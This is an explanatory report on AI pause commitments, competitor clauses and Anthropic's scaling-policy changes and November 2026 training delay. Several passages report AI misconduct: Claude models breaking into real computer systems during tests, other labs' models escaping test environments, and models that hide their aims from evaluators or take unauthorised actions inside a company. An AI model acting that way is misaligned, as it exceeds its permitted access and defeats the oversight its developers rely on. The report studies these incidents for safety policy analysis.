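In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three abilities people need to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

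In a conditional pause, the developer needs restraint to stop, safety progress to remove the danger, and risk evaluation to know that the danger has gone. Suppose that during a pause, researchers find a training method that removes hidden aims. If their tests cannot distinguish the resulting model from one that has learned to hide its aims better, the developer must either stay paused even though the model is safe or resume without knowing that it is. Greenblatt made the related point that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than high confidence in 80% of the possible cases.

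More safety research does not automatically shorten a pause. Research on training methods might make the model safer without producing evidence that would convince anyone outside the team. Research on evaluation might reveal new dangers, which would make the pause longer but better justified.

Carlsmith would structure restraint much like a scaling policy, with a separate standard for each new level of capability and a realistic way of meeting it. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. He calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting", and argues that plans for a pause should include both, along with the research that the extra time is meant to allow.

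Green-lighting is hard to arrange between countries, because inspectors may need to see algorithms and other secrets before they can judge whether a system is safe. Carlsmith acknowledges that a simple halt might be a better way to begin if the danger is extreme. But he doubts countries could maintain one for decades, so they would eventually have to decide what counts as safe enough.

### Gan's model of computing power for safety

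Hubinger's incentive moves resources from scaling to safety research, but a company could also take them from serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources by modelling a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The model's numbers describe a scenario based mostly on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

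The main assumptions are:

- At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The chance that humanity loses control of AI on the way is 75%.
- Computing power doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50% of it, safety research 5% and customers 45%.
- A 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.
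- The danger ends when the AI reaches the final level.

In the model, the danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of keeping a model at the current capability level for a month, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress exposes the company for longer at each level, but it gives S more time to grow. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger.

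Half of the original safety learning continues without any dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so each further increase adds less. Raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by about 20%, and raising it from 5% to 14.8% speeds it up by about 36%.

Gan then lets a regulator cut the value of the services customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5%, or about two months' worth. The company uses the freed computing power for safety research and concentrates it early, because early knowledge reduces all later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder version of the scenario. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

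That result, which seems to leave little for Hubinger's reroute to add, changes with the assumptions. If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends, they lose a lot when that moment is delayed, so they lose less if the resources for safety research come from their share from the start. If they cannot use it, or if capability research takes more than about 64% of computing power to begin with, they lose less if the resources come from capability research. Gan notes that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should take the resources from scaling, as Hubinger wanted.

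The model cannot show whether safety research works, because Gan derived the productivity of that research from the assumed effect of a 12-month pause. The model also has no resumption criterion. In it, safety knowledge reduces the danger whether or not anyone can tell, so the problem of evaluating risk is left out. The extra research roughly halves the accumulated danger in both versions of the model, but the remaining risk, 51% in one and 14% in the other, is far above any limit that Greenblatt considered. A developer facing that risk would still be unable to make a safety case, despite having done a lot of useful research.

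### A criterion that nobody can meet

If no amount of research meets the conditions for resuming, a conditional pause becomes a ban. In 2023, critics of pausing raised the possibility of an indefinite halt. METR's template and Hubinger's advice to people who wanted a complete stop both allowed for one.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what someone thinks of never building such AI. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, regards a global pause as the plan with the best chance of survival. He hopes it would last decades, and lists alignment research and measures to extend the pause indefinitely among its possible aims. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. wolajacy adds that a temporary pause could easily become permanent, because progress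 depends on investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that society would stop and then fail to restart for an extremely long time. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about investment, since a loss of confidence would probably delay a valuable technology rather than prevent it. It is less reassuring about the standard for resuming, which people may lower if they badly want to restart and cannot meet it.

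Carlsmith thinks the standard for ending a pause can be set too high, and he criticises proposals that require something like a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. During a delay, people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation remains exposed to threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts an individual's risk of death at roughly 0.75% a year and existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

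Under this rule, a pause ends when further delay no longer reduces the danger fast enough, so it cannot become permanent merely because the standard is out of reach. But if research stalls while the risk is still 20%, the rule would favour resuming even though nobody knows how to make the next model safe. It would also be a poor rule for a company to apply to itself, since the company could spend little on safety research during the pause, make slow progress, and then cite that as a reason to resume.

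## Ways a pause can be avoided or ended without better safeguards

A developer whose safeguards are late can avoid or end a pause without doing any safety research. It can invoke a competitor clause, which lets it relax its commitments because of what other developers do, or it can rewrite its policy. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024. In February 2026, before any threshold had forced it to stop training, it dropped its commitment to pause.

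### Competitor clauses

METR's 2023 template suggested that a policy could let its developer keep scaling if careless developers were rushing ahead while cautious ones slowed down. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to acknowledge an immediate risk of catastrophe from AI systems, including its own.

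Anthropic's first policy, which assessed each model as if rivals' models did not exist, had a much narrower exception. As GovAI points out, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened, when AI would help with the defence. A commercial rival with poor security would have been very unlikely to qualify.

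In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic widened the exception so that it no longer required an emergency. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI concludes that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

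OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

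Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, was less definite. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some companies adopt them. The company warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar, but it did not specify what a competitor would have to do to release it from the framework.

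A competitor clause makes most sense if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, since one company's safeguards then prevent little harm. But every company can make this argument about the others, so they may all end up with hardly any safeguards. OpenAI's last condition, that it remain more protective than the other company, limits this because two companies can't both meet it. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy has no such condition.

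### Changing the text

A company can also loosen a requirement shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That version no longer required Anthropic to protect model weights against employees with access to the systems that process them.

Narrowing the standard shortens or prevents a pause, as faster engineering does, because the safeguards become sufficient sooner even though they stay the same.

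Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a revised policy as late as the day it takes effect. Karnofsky, an adviser on the policy at Anthropic who led the work on version 3.0, rejected the idea that the company could revise its commitments whenever it liked. He had started pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wanted future changes to meet some resistance, but less than this one had. Smaller amendments can be much faster. Version 2.2 came six weeks after version 2.1.

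### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, subject to the competitor clause. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

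| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
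| Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, red-teaming and published reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

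The columns differ little in the first row, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ most in the last row, where Anthropic recommends that the industry show that even a company's chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not guarantee the safety of its own systems at that level.

GovAI compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place but had weakened its promises for later models. Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-level attackers, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also no longer promises to make an affirmative case for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories without giving a reason.

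Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades its own progress towards them. The goals are not binding, so missing one might embarrass the company but would not oblige it to stop training. Anthropic does promise to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

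Anthropic publishes the second kind of document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released and internal models that pose significant additional risks. Earlier reports on individual models focused on test results and safeguards. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also estimate the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where the company falls short of its recommendations for the industry.

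If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, but continues partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it must now describe in these reports how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. This is a stronger internal check than in version 2.2, which only required the two officers to inform these bodies of a decision to proceed.

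Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a model in the last row of the table and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and have 30 days for their assessment, which they publish, but they can't stop the company from proceeding. GovAI objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

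### When Anthropic still promises delay

The remaining promises to delay development, in an appendix to version 3.0, apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models (the last row of the table). For AI research, a model qualifies if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model that could help novices build biological weapons would not qualify unless it was also this good at research.

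| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own overall reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
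| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first situation preserves a conditional pause with a second way out. Let T be the date on which the delay starts, S the date on which the safeguards are good enough, and L the date on which Anthropic loses its lead. Then

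length of delay = max(0, min(S, L) − T).

If the delay starts in month 6 and a competitor catches up in month 10, the promise to delay expires after four months. Safeguards that need until month 15 would then still be five months from ready.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because it would then have no significant lead and not all its rivals would be safe. The pressure to cut corners is strongest in this situation, which is also the one Anthropic had in mind when it gave up the general commitment.

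The burden of proof has also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. The promises in the appendix bind Anthropic only if there is clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Competitors rarely reveal how capable their unreleased models are or how well they protect them, so Anthropic may never be required to delay even when one of the situations has arisen.

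Karnofsky described this part of the policy as a way to signal intentions rather than a robust solution to the coordination problem. He thought a stronger version, such as a promise to pause unless competitors were known to be safe, could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody believed was good for the company or the world.

Anthropic kept revising the policy and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, along with changes to the coverage, redaction and review of these reports. It lists no change to the commitments about competitors. But version 3.0 defined highly capable models by the threshold for automated AI research, so the new threshold could change when those commitments apply.

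### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic gave up the commitment mainly because of a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all developers do, and Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the world could become less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

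Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. But its tests gave ambiguous results, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safeguards also looked increasingly unattainable for one company alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

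Karnofsky added that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the corresponding safeguards by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. As GovAI explains, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold with such consequences. Anthropic's own staff would have judged the evidence knowing that their work might be halted if they found that a model had crossed a threshold.

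The old policy worked where its demands were difficult but achievable. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without it. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on that work, and the policy gave them a common goal. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he concluded that companies respond best to ambitious targets they can reach, and he designed the Roadmap around such targets.

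Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already had a competitor clause, so Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause if a careless rival caught up. Karnofsky did not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he argued that the Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy because teams needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. GovAI thought that keeping the clause in reserve would encourage Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. It preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than keep a commitment it would not follow in practice.

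GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. A pause commitment discourages a company from releasing an inadequately protected model, since outsiders can point to the broken promise. An actual pause would also be a credible warning and might prompt others to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect. GovAI became more positive because it valued the new reports and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing anything comparable.

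Karnofsky disputed that a unilateral pause would send a useful warning. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that a proposal for a general pause is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so falling behind might make such a pause less likely. He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had described some in a private document, but did not think he could define them well enough for a commitment.

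These arguments are stronger against a promise to pause in every case than against binding promises in general. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or to getting board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would have let a careless competitor take the lead. GovAI also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

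A commenter on Karnofsky's explanation made the more basic objection that a company can stop being cautious, so a developer that responds to a reckless rival by moving as fast as it can may no longer count as the cautious one. Anthropic's case for staying in the race assumes it would continue to behave better than the companies it is trying to keep up with.

### Whether the pause was a promise

Karnofsky said the people who developed scaling policies in 2023 wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks. He said they had never intended a voluntary pause by one company, and that a substantial pause without regulation was not a core goal. He thought unilateral commitments had never been a good idea, and wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression of containing them. He accepted that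 Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Good evidence supports Karnofsky's account of the designers' aims. METR's template had an escape clause, and in 2023 he stressed that scaling policies could build a consensus for regulation. In a later report on such commitments, he wrote that developers would delay AI if needed to get safeguards in place, but he also recommended clauses that would release developers from their commitments if a less careful actor was close to overtaking them.

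In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its scaling outstripped its safety procedures, and it left out the broad escape clause that METR had offered. Readers had no reason to think that an ordinary careless competitor would release Anthropic from this commitment. Anthropic added such a clause in a footnote to version 2.0, but still described the policy on the first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's account of what he and others hoped to achieve does not change what Anthropic had published before he joined full-time in January 2025.

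Some critics had also relied on what they heard in person. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. When he asked about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward the state of the art, which he thought the company had broken, they replied that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold them to it. He did not extend this criticism to Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been clear and consistent.

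Another commenter said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also accused the company of breaking its promises. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in these complaints, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what. He had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and would never have agreed that only its details could change.

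The critic who had spoken to the employees replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic had to spend a year replacing the policy and then face criticism for it. But it was willing to do both, and it replaced the policy before the higher thresholds could require anything of it. GovAI accepted most of the company's reasons for the change but faulted it for never correcting the belief that the pause was binding.

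### Pauses that end if rivals do not follow

In November 2026, Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving argued over whether a company that had not promised to pause should do so alone. Alexander's *Against SURA* opposes the view that safety-minded companies, their employees and whole countries must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this definition and sets out the argument behind it.

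Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C, his name for everything else. Plan C goes better if leading companies take the danger seriously. If those companies stop and their most worried employees resign, the race continues without them. Alexander therefore thinks campaigning for unilateral stops sacrifices Plan C for the sake of Plan A, and may not even help achieve Plan A.

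Irving replied that Alexander had criticized the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's plan, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research, by halting either only its large training runs or smaller experiments as well. The company defines the pause using its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It then works with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen it. If the pause does not cause others to stop, the company resumes training.

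That last step answers the complaint that a company which stops alone leaves the race, but it also lets the pause end without any progress on safety. The company would resume because its rivals had kept going, and its model would be as dangerous as the one it had stopped training, except for whatever its alignment researchers had achieved in the meantime.

Irving's plan resembles a competitor clause, except that the company pauses first. A company that only promises to pause if its competitors do can wait for them to move. Irving denied that such a promise is always easier to obtain than a pause. It requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. If the evidence stays ambiguous, a company that is waiting for its rivals never pauses. A company that pauses first has at least stopped for a while, and it gives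 its rivals something definite to respond to.

A company that pauses to see whether its competitors will follow loses part of its lead if they don't. After a two-month pause, a company that was three months ahead would have a lead of about one month, and a company that was one month ahead would be behind. Karnofsky had argued in February that some companies not far behind the frontier would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity. If he was right, a trial pause would probably fail and weaken the company that tried it. But the public and governments would also see who had refused to stop, which they could not learn from a company's private judgement about its competitors.

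Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that a global pause might well fail and that people should prepare for that. He was unsure, but expected reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even if it did. He also argued that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objected to the fallback itself. He describes it as a plan in which the good companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. He thought this was in practice the same plan that people follow when they openly want their own side to dominate. Each side thinks it is the good one and accelerates for that reason. Like the delay Anthropic promises when it is clearly ahead, the delay in this plan ends when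 the lead does.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he had never favoured racing over bargaining. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to agree. His position is fairly close to that of Irving, who also wants other companies to join. They differ mainly over whether one company should stop before it knows that the others will.

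The same question arises between countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the offer was serious. Under this plan, development would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

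Lifland was responding to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, delayed training that November. Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the United States would have to resume long before the safeguards were ready if the negotiations failed.

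## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

The essay that Lifland was answering appeared on 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed rules for the whole industry and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken by itself. Three of those steps held back the company's own models, each at a different stage:

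| What Anthropic did | Reason Amodei gave | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Put off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | The company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had | Security of the model weights and quality of alignment |
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models | The classifiers |
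| Delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff | It was still testing the model | Monitoring and controls inside the company |

Some reporters conflated the training delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and that researchers now had six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions the release in its headline but describes the training delay in its text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguished the two. The six-week delay applies only to a model that Anthropic had not started to train. The release pause affects launches that were already planned, and Amodei did not say how long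 it would last.

The delay covered pretraining but not research and development in general, so staff could still run smaller experiments and refine models they had already trained. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to the current Claude models.

### What each pause is waiting for

The release pause is the most like the conditional pauses that METR described in 2023. Anthropic judged a safeguard too weak for its more capable models and is holding back launches until that safeguard improves. It can measure some of the improvement quickly, because the automated system it finished in October can attack a repaired biological-weapons filter in a day or two. But Anthropic chose the standard and decides when the classifiers have met it. Amodei described it only as the standard "we believe more capable models require".

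The delay to internal use concerned a different danger, that a model working inside the company might take unauthorised actions there. A misuse classifier on the public service would not prevent that. Amodei described this delay in the past tense, so it may be over. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its existing process for reviewing new models before internal deployment.

The training delay fits the template least well. Under a scaling policy, the standard is fixed and a test shows that a model has become too dangerous for the current safeguards. Here Anthropic raised the standard and then found that it fell short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

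*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, discusses three cases from earlier in the year in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The delay is also meant to improve security and alignment. Even if Amodei's statement is true, the summer's events could have influenced what the company regarded as an adequate standard.

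His statement is also consistent with the discovery of a new capability. Nolan reported that, on the weekend before the essay, people in the industry were sharing rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown or based on wrong information.

### When Anthropic will be satisfied

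According to Amodei, Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This implies a criterion for resuming, but a vaguer one than those in version 2.2 of the scaling policy, which listed the attackers the company had to keep out and the kinds of evidence it would collect. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Johnson, Nolan and Lotz, 2026) mentions no threshold for the January decision and no report that Anthropic would publish before it resumes.

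Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, the only figure he gave for security. That indicates a lot of work, but without knowing how many issues remain or how serious they are, nobody can tell whether a thief could still take the weights.

Anthropic's plans suggest that the January standard will be well below its eventual goal. The Roadmap's deadline for most of the planned security improvements is July 2027, about six months after pretraining is due to start. Unless the company is far ahead of that schedule, it will train the model without many of them. This may be reasonable if the most important improvements come first, but Anthropic would have to explain which ones it needed before starting.

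Anthropic has some ways to show whether security and alignment improve during the delay. Its next Risk Report is due by February, six months after the last. Since version 3.2 of the scaling policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic has also given "employee-like access" to staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, who may be able to see for themselves whether security and alignment improve. Whether outsiders find out depends on what these evaluators are allowed to publish.

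EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added a goal to its Roadmap in October. The goal is to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, at about the time of the decision, or explain why it has not. The framework could make "satisfied" a condition that outsiders can check, although the goal does not require this.

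One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its time and chips for post-training, so a gap before the next run would be normal. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because days before its shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. None of this shows that the delay was fake, but outsiders would need the original training schedule to know how much Anthropic gave up, and the embedded evaluators are better placed to see it.

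### Whether Anthropic had to hold back

Neither the scaling policy nor the Roadmap seems to have required the training delay. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it could not unilaterally commit to its industry-wide recommendations. The only remaining promises to delay were those that version 3.0 made for highly capable models.

Those promises had become more relevant by November. Constantin reported that a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. If the promises are unchanged since version 3.0, the company now has the kind of model they cover. But the first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence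 that every competitor at this level can show it has contained the risk. Such evidence is hard to imagine after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments.

The release pause is closer to something Anthropic had promised. The company planned to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include such filters, on models that could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Releasing such a model with weaker filters would have broken that plan. But Amodei said that more capable models need better classifiers than the company had, which is a judgement about what protections should come after ASL-3.

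The Roadmap's non-binding goals did not require the release pause either. The goal on red-teaming classifiers concerned only how well the company could find jailbreaks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that the company called these public goals rather than commitments, and that it had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. By November Anthropic was holding models back anyway, which counts against anyone who expected it to do only what it had promised. But Anthropic can also resume whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

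### The staff transfers

Over the preceding months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). Nolan reported that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

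The transfers are the best evidence so far for Hubinger's prediction that a company which slows its scaling will put more effort into safety. They are also a sacrifice for Anthropic, because people who can train frontier models are scarce and its rivals would like to hire them. The transfers are indefinite, so they may outlast the delay.

The evidence for Hubinger's mechanism is weaker. He expected a company to move resources because it could not resume scaling until it passed a test it did not control. Anthropic decided on the delay and the transfers itself, and the first transfers came months before the announcement, so the delay may not have caused them. The incentive he described is easier to see in the release pause. Better classifiers would let Anthropic sell its new models, so it has a commercial reason to put good engineers on safeguards, but nobody outside the company can give it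 the same reward for understanding a model's aims.

The size of the shift is also unclear without knowing how many people remain on capability work. Moving staff does not necessarily move computing power, which was the resource in Gan's model. A hundred researchers with few chips may learn less about alignment than a smaller group with many chips.

### How much time the delay buys

According to Amodei, six weeks is a long time in this industry because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models and are much closer to one another. But a delay's effect on a company's position in the race is separate from its effect on when anyone builds dangerous AI. Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate.

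The delay has so little effect because research continues. While the large run is on hold, staff can improve training methods in smaller experiments, and the company can install more chips. The run that starts in January can then use both. At the growth rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, the effective compute of leading models grows by a factor of about 1.5 in six weeks. If that growth continued in full during the delay, the January model would be more capable than the November model would have been, and the next generation might arrive almost on schedule.

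The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model, which its researchers would have used to build the next one. As a rough illustration, if the new model made research 6% faster than the existing models do, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one.

Another of Anthropic's measures limits that help directly. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. The period ends on a set date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe, so it is not a conditional pause, but it gives testers two weeks to find problems before the model starts to influence its successor.

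Lifland estimated the effect if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development:

| Milestone | Median postponement from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development | About 2 weeks |
| AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

The wait has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model, and because each wait slows research more as the models become more useful. If a new model would double the pace of research, a two-week wait means the company makes two weeks' worth of progress instead of four. The comparison may slightly overstate the wait's effect relative to the one-time training delay, because Anthropic has not promised to keep up the wait for the whole of takeoff. The estimates are medians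 from an uncertain forecasting model, so the difference between days and weeks is more informative than the exact figures.

### What a short delay could still achieve

A delay can be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time. There are no weights to steal until training starts, so if an important security improvement will be ready in December, a run that starts in January is protected by it from the first day, whereas a run that started in November would have gone without it for weeks. A delay also helps with alignment work that changes pretraining data or methods, because staff cannot easily add it once the run is finished.

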